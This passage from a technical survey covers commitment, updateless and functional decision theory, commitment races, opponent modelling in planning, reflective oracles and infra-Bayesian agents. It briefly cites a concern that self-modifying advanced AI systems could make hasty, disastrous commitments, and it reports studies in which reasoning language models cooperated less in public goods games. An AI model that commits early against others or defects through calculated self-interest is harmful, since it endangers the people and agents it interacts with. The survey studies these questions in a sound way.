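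The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. If it plays Down with probability $d$, the follower expects $1-d$ from Left and $d$ from Right. Right is therefore a best response whenever $d$ is at least one half, and the leader then earns $3(1-d) + 2d = 3-d$. The leader earns 2.49 at $d = 0.51$, and 2.5 at $d = 0.5$ if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. The follower must see the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If it saw the result, it would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and an even mixture would earn the leader only 1.5.

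A leader that can commit to a mixed strategy never does worse than it would in equilibrium, with the same proviso about ties. It can commit to its own equilibrium strategy, and the follower's equilibrium reply is still a best response to that. In two-player zero-sum games such as matching pennies, commitment doesn't help, because the best commitment is the equilibrium strategy.

For larger games, Conitzer describes a method that he and Sandholm published in 2006. It takes the follower's actions one at a time. For each follower action $s_2^*$, it finds the leader's probabilities $p(s_1)$ that solve

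$$\max_p \sum_{s_1} p(s_1)\,u_1(s_1,s_2^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s_1} p(s_1)\,\big[u_2(s_1,s_2^*) - u_2(s_1,s_2)\big] \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } s_2,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two players' payoffs. The constraint ensures that $s_2^*$ really is a best response. Everything here is linear in the probabilities, so each problem is a *linear program*, which computers solve efficiently. The leader then takes the best of the solutions. In the example, the program for Left maximises $1-d$ subject to $d \le \tfrac12$ and returns 1. The program for Right maximises $3-d$ subject to $d \ge \tfrac12$ and returns 2.5.

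This takes time polynomial in the size of the game, whereas nobody has found a polynomial-time method for computing a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game. In *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011) merged the separate programs into one, which usually ran faster on games with 50 actions per player.

However, the leader's payoff from the best mixed commitment depends heavily on how the follower breaks ties. If the follower answers the even mixture with Left, which is equally good for it, the leader gets 0.5 instead of 2.5. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that, for almost all payoffs, the best commitment is either a single action with no such risk or a mixed strategy for which another of the follower's best responses leaves the leader worse off.

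The leader can accept a lower payoff in exchange for a safety margin against the follower's mistakes. If the leader plays Down 60% of the time, it earns 2.4, and a follower that chooses Left by mistake loses 0.2. At 51%, the follower loses only 0.02 by the same mistake, so a slightly careless follower is more likely to make it.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began to use this kind of commitment in August 2007. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the program, ARMOR, which schedules vehicle checkpoints and canine patrols. The police are the leader, and the attackers are followers who can watch the patrols before choosing a target. ARMOR allows for several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and probability. It computes the best mixed strategy, which gives more weight to valuable targets, and draws each day's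 schedule from it.

*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that three canine units on ARMOR's schedule protected the terminals better in the game model than six placed uniformly at random. Changing how attackers break ties made little difference in the model. ARMOR's schedules also beat uniformly random ones in laboratory games against human volunteers. The effect on real attackers is much harder to establish because nobody can count the attacks the patrols deterred.

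### Policy selection without a commitment device

The airport police can commit because attackers see the patrols for weeks. A program may have no way to bind itself, and someone may predict it before it has done anything. *Updateless decision theory* has the agent act as if it had committed at the start. It picks the policy that looks best before any observations,

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_w P(w)\, u(w, \pi),$$

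where $w$ ranges over the ways the world might be, $P(w)$ is the agent's initial probability for each, and $u(w,\pi)$ is the value of following $\pi$ there. The policy can prescribe different actions after different observations, but an observation never changes the weights $P(w)$.

A puzzle called *counterfactual mugging* illustrates the difference. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that updates on seeing tails refuses, because paying would now only lose it $100. An updateless agent pays, because a policy of paying earns $4,950 on average and a policy of refusing earns nothing.

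Functional decision theory reaches similar conclusions by different reasoning. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and the agent asks which output would have the best results. If a predictor runs the same function, it must get the same result as the agent, just as two working calculators must give the same answer for 7 × 8. Levinstein and Soares call this link *subjunctive dependence* in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

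A functional agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, since a different output from its decision function would have meant a different prediction. It also refuses to pay the researcher who asks for $100 million, because the scandal doesn't depend on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares claim a further advantage in a case called Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver will rescue a man from the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her once they reach town. Causal and evidential agents would keep their money in town, because the rescue would already have happened. The driver foresees this and leaves them in the desert, but she rescues the functional agent because she predicts that it will pay.

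In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett proposes a compromise that keeps the causal rule but applies it to policies, arguing that predictors and simulations respond to policies. His agent also declines to condition on some of its observations because, he argues, it could not otherwise give reliable assurances.

### The philosophical objections

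In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill objects that the theory sometimes recommends an option that is certain to be worse. In his example, an agent must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill the agent if it takes that box, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. If she had predicted the left one, she would have put no bomb in either box. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent can see the bomb, but functional decision theory still recommends the left box, because a policy of taking it kills the agent with probability $10^{-24}$, while a policy of taking the right box almost always costs $100.

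Defenders reply that a rule against accepting sure losses also costs money. Suppose a predictor offers a bet on a fair coin in which the agent wins $2 or loses $1, but pays out only if it predicts that the agent would pay after losing. An agent that never accepts a sure loss would refuse to pay, so it can never win. An agent that would pay earns $0.50 per bet on average.

For a designer, the reply works only if the predictor is as reliable as it is in the story. Suppose the agent starts with a one-in-a-million suspicion that the predictor is a fraud who plants a bomb for everyone. If it values its life at more than $100 million, taking the right-hand box is then the better policy. An updateless agent cannot later correct a mistake in this probability.

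MacAskill also argues that the theory fails to recommend one-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. For example, a predictor might base its prediction on the agent's nationality, without running anything like the agent's decision function. Defenders accept that the agent should take both boxes in that case, because its choice makes no difference to the prediction. MacAskill replies that the theory's recommendation then changes abruptly with small physical details of how the predictor works. This seems a weaker objection, since the best choice can change abruptly under any theory when a probability crosses a threshold.

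His most serious objection is that the theory doesn't make clear what it means for a function to return a different output. If a function returns "one box", it is mathematically impossible for it to return "two boxes", and nobody has a general account of what would follow if it did. It is also unclear when two physical systems count as running the same function. Defenders concede that this is a major gap, but they point to simplified models in which the reasoning works and argue that causal theorists face the same problem when they reason about a deterministic program.

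Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which agents who use functional decision theory end up worse off than those who use causal decision theory. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he also thinks that his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he might never have been born. He would rather exist miserably than not exist, so the theory recommends that he have children. A man in the same position who uses causal decision theory has no children and is happier.

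Proponents of functional decision theory usually claim that it does best only on "fair" problems, in which payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do and not on which theory it follows. The critique *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* describes a government that tortures everyone who accepts functional decision theory. This case, like the five-star dinner for causal theorists, is no evidence about which theory is right. Schwarz's case is harder to dismiss as unfair, because the father's choice determined whether the son exists.

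### Agent simulates predictor

Ignoring observations is not enough if the agent can work out the prediction itself. Soares and Fallenstein cite a puzzle from the forum Less Wrong, *agent simulates predictor*, in which an agent facing Newcomb's problem has far more computing power than the predictor.

The agent first runs the predictor's entire calculation, which takes it little compute, and learns whether the opaque box is full. Treating the contents as fixed, it then takes both boxes, as a causal planner would. The predictor is too weak to run the agent, but it can work out from the agent's code that the agent will learn the prediction and take both boxes, whatever the prediction is. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

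A weaker agent that couldn't finish the simulation would still be uncertain about the prediction. It could treat the prediction as linked to its own choice, take one box and get $1,000,000. The stronger agent gets $999,000 less because it can think further. Declining to update on observations would not have helped the stronger agent, because it learned the prediction by calculating it.

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes that the agent choose its policy at an early stage of its reasoning. He models that reasoning with a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on whether each statement is true. If $P_n$ stands for the agent's beliefs after $n$ stages, the agent first runs the market for a much smaller number of stages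 $f(n)$ and chooses

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{f(n)}\left[U \mid \text{policy} = p\right].$$

The agent then lets the market run on to stage $n$ and takes the action $\pi_n(P_n)$. The policy can use everything the agent learns in between, but the agent's early beliefs determine how it uses that information. The agent occasionally tries a random policy to keep its estimates accurate.

Suppose the predictor runs for $g(n)$ stages and $f(n)$ is well below that. When the agent chooses its policy, it does not yet know the prediction, so it can still expect a full box if its policy is to one-box. It commits to one-boxing even if it later learns what the box holds. The predictor has time to reproduce this choice, sees that the agent will one-box, and fills the box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent can one-box just over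 95% of the time and average almost $50 more than it would by always one-boxing.

It is hard to choose $f$. If the agent chooses its policy too early, its beliefs are close to arbitrary, and so is the policy. With $f(n) = \log_2 n$, one of the growth rates Demski suggests, an agent that runs for a million stages would choose its policy after about 20. If the agent chooses too late, it has already worked out the prediction, and the predictor has already responded to an agent that would work it out before choosing. The right moment depends on how fast the predictor is, which the agent may not know when it has to decide.

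Demski calls the method a dirty trick and offers no principle for choosing $f$. In a comment on the post, Martín Soto argues that no general principle can exist, because an agent can know which information to ignore only if it has already thought about that information or started with the right beliefs by luck. Adding intermediate stages, each choosing how to use the next, helps in some cases but leaves the same trade-off.

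The method also does not solve every problem. In Demski's *Troll Bridge*, crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 5, but if the agent crosses while trying a random policy, a troll blows up the bridge and the outcome is worth 0. Demski sketches a proof that the agent will conclude that crossing always leads to 0, and so will cross only on random trials. A slower-growing $f$ only delays this. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments.

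### Commitment races

When both sides can fix their choice in advance, each has a reason to do so first. In the game of *Chicken*, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose each gets 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets +1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel first can expect +1, because the other driver's best response is to swerve. If both throw away their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

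A driver can benefit from not looking at what the other driver is doing. A driver who learns that the other has committed to going straight will want to swerve, so the other gains by committing. A driver removes that gain by resolving to go straight before finding out, provided others can predict this. But the resolution is only safe if the other driver hasn't made the same one. If the other commits with probability $y$, committing blindly has an average payoff of $1 - 11y$. Waiting to see and then swerving in either case has an average payoff of $-y$, if an uncommitted opponent also swerves. Committing is then better only when $y$ is below 10%, and a driver who commits early has little evidence about $y$.

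Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who choose purely by expected consequences want to make commitments as soon as possible, and that making them too soon can be disastrous. He suggests that this problem may arise when people build advanced AI systems and let them modify themselves, though he calls his claims strong, vague and weakly held.

People disagree about whether updatelessness solves this. Those who think it does argue that an updateless agent has no need to hurry, because it always behaves as though it had committed at the start. An opponent therefore gains nothing by committing first. However, two updateless agents can each decide at the start to go straight. The best policy for each depends on the other's, and for each driver, Chicken has an equilibrium in which the other gives way, so choosing whole policies does not settle which driver does.

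In practice, an agent's "start" is also some early stage of its reasoning. An agent that stops to choose at stage 1,000 can easily predict one that stopped at stage 20, and then does best to swerve. This gives every agent a reason to stop sooner, when it knows less about the others. Demski expects the outcome to change dramatically when agents choose at different stages. So far, updatelessness seems more likely to move the race to an earlier point in reasoning than to end it.

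An agent can reduce the incentive to race to commit without always going straight. Suppose it swerves against an uncommitted opponent, but goes straight 10% of the time against one that has committed. An opponent that predicts this expects $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 10 = -0.1$ from committing, and does better by swerving. Against an opponent that has committed without checking, the policy earns −1.9 on average, compared with −1 for always swerving.

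### When it pays not to calculate

An agent can also gain trust by not calculating. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, model this with a repeated game. In each round, a sealed envelope contains the size of the first player's temptation to defect. The first player chooses whether to look inside, then cooperates or defects. The second player sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship.

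Suppose cooperating earns each player 1 per round and the relationship continues with probability 0.9, so cooperation is worth 10 to the first player. The temptation to defect is worth 2 in 90% of rounds and 30 in the other 10%. If the first player always looks at the temptation before choosing, it will defect whenever the temptation is 30, because 30 is more than the 10 it would get from cooperating. If the second player loses 20 from each defection, it can expect $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 20 = -1.1$ per round with a partner who looks, so it does better to leave.

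If the second player leaves anyone who looks or defects, the first player does best to cooperate without looking. Defecting would earn it 4.8 on average, compared with 10 from continuing. Looking would be useful if the first player could do it secretly, so the result depends on the second player noticing. A program is in a similar position if others can inspect it or measure how long it thinks.

The evidence that people cooperate more when they think less is mixed. *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reported that people gave more to a common pot under time pressure. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of the experiments. Among participants who obeyed the time limits, those who had to decide quickly gave about 10 percentage points more. But about two-thirds of the people under time pressure had missed the deadline, and the difference disappeared when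 the researchers included everyone. The apparent effect may therefore reflect who managed to answer in time.

Language models allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can vary the amount of reasoning directly. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) used a *public goods game*. Each player has 100 points and can keep them or put them into a pool that is doubled and shared equally. In a group of four, a player gets back only half a point for each point they contribute, but everyone ends up with 200 if all contribute. GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning phase, contributed 96% of the time, while the reasoning model o1 contributed 20%. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step cut its cooperation by nearly half.

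The two models also differ in training, so the prompting result is better evidence that reasoning itself matters. In a single round, a player that keeps its points earns more whatever the others do, so the drop in giving doesn't show that reasoning made the models worse at pursuing their own interests. In the repeated games, which are more direct evidence on that question, groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less.

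*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) added a way to enforce cooperation. Agents chose whether to join an institution whose members could pay to enforce contributions, and then chose how much to contribute. Reasoning models again cooperated less. GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024, so these experiments may be weak evidence about the models of 2026. They also leave open whether a model would reason its way to a cooperative policy if its partners could see how it decided.

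## Modelling the other agents inside the search

To score an action or a policy, a planner has to simulate how the other agents will respond. In Chicken, for instance, whether a driver should commit blindly depends on how likely the other driver is to do the same. The simplest model is a fixed forecast of the others' moves. A planner can also assume they will pick whatever reply is worst for it, or it can start with several possible types of agent and narrow them down by observation. The most demanding model treats the others as planners who are modelling the first planner in return.

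### How much harder an opponent makes planning

Suppose a planner acts alone and wants to know whether it can reach a goal in 20 moves. Finding a plan may take a long search, but the plan is only 20 moves long, and a computer can check it quickly by simulating the moves. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly.

If an opponent replies after each move, a list of 20 moves is not enough, because the best second move depends on the first reply. With two possible replies each time, a full strategy has to specify $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{19} = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. The planner now faces a question of the form

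$$\exists x_1\;\forall y_1\;\exists x_2\;\forall y_2\;\dots\;\exists x_{20}:\ \text{the planner reaches its goal},$$

meaning that there is a first move $x_1$ such that, for every reply $y_1$, there is a second move $x_2$, and so on. Problems of this form are typical of *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. Search needs little memory because it can examine one line of play at a time and then forget it. Every NP problem is also in PSPACE. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE contains harder problems as well, though nobody has proved it.

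The comparison only holds when plans are reasonably short. Some one-player puzzles, including Sokoban, can take so many moves to solve that they are as hard as any problem in PSPACE. An opponent also adds much less difficulty if the planner knows exactly how it will reply to every move, because a plan is then a list of moves again. A fixed forecast reduces the computation needed for planning in the same way.

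### Fixed forecasts and the freezing robot

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a problem that can arise when a robot forecasts where each pedestrian will walk and then plans a path around the forecasts. In a dense crowd, every path forward looks unsafe, so the robot stops or makes a pointless detour. Vague forecasts might explain this. If the error in a walker's predicted position grows by half a metre per second, then four seconds ahead a single walker could be anywhere across a four-metre corridor.

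But Trautman and Krause argue that better forecasts of individuals would not solve the problem. People get through crowds because others make room for them as they approach, and a forecast that ignores the robot leaves this out. Their planner uses a joint model of everyone's paths, including the robot's, in which paths that nearly collide are improbable. On recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, it chose paths about as good as the ones the pedestrians took, or better.

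A planner can go further and choose actions for their effect on others. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues model a human driver as someone who plans well for a reward function, which they estimate from recorded driving. If $u_R$ is the car's plan over the next few seconds, the model gives the driver's best response $u_H^*(u_R)$, and the car solves

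$$\max_{u_R}\; r_R\big(u_R,\, u_H^*(u_R)\big),$$

where $r_R$ is the car's own reward. The car is a leader and the driver a follower, as in a Stackelberg game. Nobody programmed the car to signal, but it worked out that it could merge in front of a driver to make them slow down, or back up slightly at a junction to let them go first. In a driving simulator, people mostly responded as the car intended.

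This approach takes more computation, because the car has to solve the driver's planning problem for each plan it considers. It can also be dangerous if the model of the driver is wrong. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as the time saved by merging is good, merging is worthwhile only if the driver brakes more than about 99.9% of the time. The model also covers only a driver's response to one manoeuvre, so it leaves out what drivers learn after months of sharing the road with such cars.

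A wrong forecast of the opponent hurts some planners more than others. In *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, Goodman and Lucas (2020) compared two planners in Ground War, a simple real-time strategy game in which two sides move forces around a map. One used Monte Carlo tree search. The other used a *rolling horizon evolutionary algorithm*, which makes random changes to a single plan of up to four actions and keeps each change that improves the simulated result. Both planners had 50 simulations per decision and forecast the opponent with hand-written rules, one of which set how large a numerical advantage the opponent needed before attacking.

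Forecasting that the opponent would attack only at odds of 10 to 1 helped the evolutionary planner only if the real opponent attacked at 9 or 10 to 1. Otherwise the planner did better by assuming that the opponent would do nothing. Tree search benefited from almost any forecast in these tests. Goodman and Lucas suspected that the evolutionary planner suffers more from a wrong forecast because its whole four-action plan depends on it, whereas tree search spends most of its effort on the first action. Shortening the plans to a single action helped only a little, so this is at most part of the explanation.

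In round-robin tournaments, forecasting the opponent's moves with a fixed, hand-written rule did not help either planner on average. The evolutionary planner won 57.0% of its games without a forecast and between 51.1% and 53.9% with one of the rules. Tree search won 53.4% without a forecast and just under 52% with a rule. It did best, at 54.5%, when it also used tree search to choose the opponent's moves. These averages depend on which programs entered, and the programs were only about as good as a competent novice.

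### Worst-case opponents and sets of types

A planner that expects the worst reply needs no information about the opponent's habits. In a two-player zero-sum game this assumption is reasonable, since whatever is worst for the planner is best for the opponent. In other games it can be useless. A worst-case partner in the coordination game would always choose the option the planner didn't, so both options are worth 0 and the planner has no reason to prefer either.

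Type-based planners instead start with a list of policies the other agent might be following and a probability for each. After seeing the other agent take action $a$ in situation $s$, the planner updates the probability $b(\theta)$ of each type $\theta$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,\theta(a \mid s)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,\theta'(a \mid s)}.$$

Suppose cautious drivers slow down at a junction 90% of the time and aggressive drivers 20% of the time, and the planner initially assigns each type a probability of 50%. If a driver fails to slow down, the probability that they are aggressive rises to 89%, and a second failure raises it to 98%.

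Ideally, the planner also takes into account what it will learn later. For example, it might edge forward at a junction to see whether the other driver brakes. A method that needs less computation works out the best response to each type in advance and averages their values using the current probabilities. This method never chooses an action in order to gain information, because it treats the type as known from the next step on.

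*Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) shows how quickly a full search over types grows. At each step, the search considers every combination of the planner's action, the others' types and the others' actions. With two agents, five actions and 30 types, that is 750 combinations per step, or about 560,000 for two steps. With four agents and 85 types for each of the other three, it is about 384 million per step.

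One study tested 13 planners on a grid where each agent has to reach its own goal without colliding. The simplest planners that took others into account were *safe agents*. At each step, a safe agent rules out any move that could cause a collision, whatever the others do next, and takes the remaining move that brings it closest to its goal. A safe agent can wait forever if another agent stops on its shortest path, much like the freezing robot. An enhanced version treats an agent that has stood still for long enough as an obstacle and goes around it.

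This table gives the average number of steps to the goal with 50 agents, where a collision counts as 256 steps:

| Planner | Ordinary opponents | Opponents that sometimes chase it | Copies of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the others | 182 | 194 | 256 |
| Safe agent | 112 | 79 | 77 |
| Enhanced safe agent | 75 | 80 | 209 |
| Best tree search with types | 119 | 133 | too slow to run |

Tree search did badly at this scale because it could examine only a tiny part of the tree. It was further handicapped against chasers because its list of agent types included only agents heading for goals of their own. With only four agents, exhaustive tree search narrowly beat the enhanced safe agent against ordinary opponents, but safe agents still did better against chasers. The enhanced safe agent did poorly against copies of itself, probably because it assumes that an agent standing still will stay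 there. That assumption is less reliable when all the agents are waiting for one another.

More computing time does not make up for a wrong list of types. In *POSGGym*, Schwartz, Newbury and colleagues gave planners a list of five or six policies the other agent might follow, then tested them with partners and opponents drawn from either that list or a different one. The games hid part of the state, so planners also had to infer what the others had seen. When the list was right, more search generally improved play, and the strongest method combined search with a policy trained against the listed agents. When the list was wrong, this method lost its advantage over the trained policy alone, and its results got slightly worse as search time rose from 0.1 to 20 seconds per move.

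The trained policy also did worse with unfamiliar agents, but it beat every planner that used search without training, whether or not the list was right. Each policy took up to 48 hours to train on 32 processors and a graphics card, so the methods did not use equal amounts of computation. The lists were short, and a more varied one might have reduced the gap.

### Planners that model each other

Zhu and Lin assume that the other agents ignore history and do not learn. If another agent updates its beliefs about the planner, a fixed type describes it poorly. The planner could run a copy of the other agent's search inside its own, but the copied search may contain a model of the planner, which contains a model of the other agent, and so on.

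Many programs cut this regress off after a few levels and make a crude assumption about the agent at the lowest level. The number of simulations still multiplies with each level, so 1,000 simulations at each of three levels means a billion for a single decision. Reasoning too deeply can also be as bad as not reasoning deeply enough. In matching pennies, a planner loses if it assumes the predictor reasons one step further than the predictor actually does.

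Game theorists have looked for a way to avoid choosing a level. In one approach, each player has a prior over a class of strategies and plays the best response to its beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game learn to predict each other, and come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, if their priors contain a *grain of truth*. In the simplest case, this means that each prior gives positive probability to the strategies the other players use. If a player's prior gives the true strategies a probability of one in a million, its forecasts give any sequence of play at least a millionth of that sequence's true probability. If the forecasts kept going wrong, the probability they gave to the whole sequence would eventually fall below this limit.

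The other agents also choose best responses to their beliefs, so the class of strategies the planner considers possible must include the best responses to beliefs about that class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, apply this requirement to both the strategies and the games that players consider possible.

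Small classes of strategies can meet the condition. One example, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, is the class of all strategies that cooperate until some fixed date, or forever, but defect for good as soon as the other player defects. The best response to any belief about such a partner is also in the class, because it is either to cooperate until the partner's defection seems close enough and then defect first, or to cooperate forever. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, breaks the condition because the best response may then be outside the class.

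John Nachbar proved in 1997 that this difficulty is widespread. Roughly, if the players can learn to predict every strategy in a varied enough class, their best responses fall outside it. In matching pennies, for example, suppose the planner follows a deterministic strategy in the class, and the class also contains the predictor's strategy of working out the planner's next move and guessing it. The predictor then guesses correctly in every round. But the planner can learn to predict the predictor, so a best response to the planner's beliefs would start winning. The planner's strategy therefore cannot be a best response to its beliefs.

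### Reflective oracles

This argument depends on the planner being deterministic. If the planner tosses a coin, someone who copies its reasoning still does not know how the coin will land. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this by giving every player access to a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle.

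A query to the oracle consists of a program and a number $p$. The oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, and no if the probability is less than $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were greater than one half, the program would always output 0, and if it were less, the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half, which requires the oracle to answer yes half the time. The planner should likewise choose each side half the time in matching pennies.

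Wyeth and colleagues build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable prior over the class. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with beliefs over this class converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by switching strategy. The result covers equilibria that need mixed strategies, even though Bayesian players have no reason of their own to randomise. The 2016 paper focused on unknown games, and Wyeth and colleagues write that it did not state or prove Kalai and Lehrer's original problem entirely correctly.

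If the players don't know the game either, they reach an approximate equilibrium by *Thompson sampling*. Each player draws one possible environment at random according to its beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again, which keeps it exploring. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players reach, so two players in a coordination game could still settle on the worse option.

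No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, another program could calculate the oracle's prediction of its own output and then output the opposite. The oracles in these proofs are *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge on the right answers. However, there is no general way to tell how close the current guess is, so a planner that stops after a million steps has no guarantee that its model of the other agents is accurate.

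### Agents that predict themselves

In these constructions, the agent still treats its own choice as separate from the world it predicts. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead form beliefs over whole *universes*, each of which describes the agent together with its environment, and they predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. An agent's choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

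In Soares and Fallenstein's Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns 1 more than defecting if the other player is an exact copy, and 1 less if the other player chooses independently. An agent that weighs these payoffs by their probability cooperates if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be its copy.

The agents start with a prior that favours simple universes. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because part of the description serves for both, so the prior already makes an agent's behaviour informative about the rest of the world. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the prior contains a grain of truth, the agents converge to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is a best response given its own beliefs, including those about how similar the others are.

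This result is weaker than it may sound. In the older subjective equilibria that inspired the idea, beliefs can remain wrong about actions that nobody takes. The agents also follow the evidential rule, so they may share its faults, such as paying the honest researcher $100 million for good news. The full version can't run on any computer, because its prior covers every computable universe and it gets its grain of truth from a reflective oracle.

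Self-prediction can also replace most of an agent's search. *AIXI*, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, has beliefs over all computable environments and searches exhaustively through its possible futures. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define a variant called Self-AIXI, which has the same beliefs about the environment but also learns to predict its own actions. It chooses

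$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where $h$ is the history so far, $\xi$ is its forecast of the environment and $\zeta$ is its forecast of its own behaviour. $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ now and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. The agent compares only its immediate actions.

Suppose turning right gives a reward of 6, while turning left leads to a second junction where one exit gives 10 and the other gives nothing. AIXI works backwards from the exits and turns left. If Self-AIXI predicts that it would pick the better exit only half the time, it estimates the value of turning left at 5 and turns right. It starts turning left once it has learned that it would pick the better exit more than 60% of the time. But if it always turns right, it may never observe which exit it picks at the second junction.

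Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's under a condition that excludes cases like this. The condition is roughly that the agent's play is not much further from optimal after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. They only conjecture that Self-AIXI meets it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, report a proof that Self-AIXI becomes approximately optimal without assuming this condition. They also define an agent that has no model of the environment and learns to predict its future rewards directly. It too needs a grain of truth, because its rewards depend on a policy that depends on its predictions.

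In small experiments, a computable approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. An agent that predicts its own future choices doesn't have to search through them, but it still needs a model of the other agents and a class of hypotheses that contains those agents.

### When no model is true

A real planner's hypotheses will almost never include a complete and correct model of other agents as complex as itself. *Infra-Bayesian* agents, which grew out of work by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, allow for this by using sets of probability distributions as hypotheses. Such a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, one hypothesis could be that the predictor in matching pennies guesses heads in every even round, with no restriction on its guesses in odd rounds. The hypothesis can be true even if the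 agent could never write down the rule for odd rounds.

The agent picks the policy with the best worst case over the set:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{S}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\nu}^{\pi}[U],$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set, $\nu$ is one of the distributions in it and $U$ is the total reward. In the example, the agent plays tails in even rounds and wins every time, and tosses a coin in odd rounds to guarantee an average of 0. The agent can still use ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them. It keeps sets for *Knightian uncertainty*, where it has no basis for choosing probabilities.

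An infra-Bayesian agent also learns differently from a Bayesian one. After an observation, it keeps track of what each policy would have earned in the possibilities that the observation ruled out, whereas a Bayesian agent disregards those possibilities. In counterfactual mugging, an infra-Bayesian agent that sees tails would still credit a policy of paying with what it would have earned on heads, so it would pay, as an updateless agent would.

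Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent as a proof of concept. They tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the transparent one. It one-boxed whenever the predictor was right more than 55% of the time, which is the best policy. But they gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no set of possibilities to be cautious about. It succeeded because it compared whole policies, which an agent with ordinary probabilities could also have done.

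Aryal and colleagues tested Knightian uncertainty with two slot machines. Each pays 1 with a probability that an unknown process resets every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first machine and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and always plays the second machine. At worst, it wins an average of 0.3 less per round than it would on the better machine, whereas always playing the first could win 0.5 less. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison started out certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and some chose the first machine. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that considered all the allowed probabilities equally likely would also have chosen the second.

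In another test, the agent did have to learn. One machine paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the better-paying machine occasionally cost 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that knew this did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. A Bayesian agent that thought only 1% were risky had a median regret of about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

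These tests all involved single-step decisions with a handful of hypotheses, and the agent never faced another agent that was learning about it.

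## Searching when agents hold hidden information

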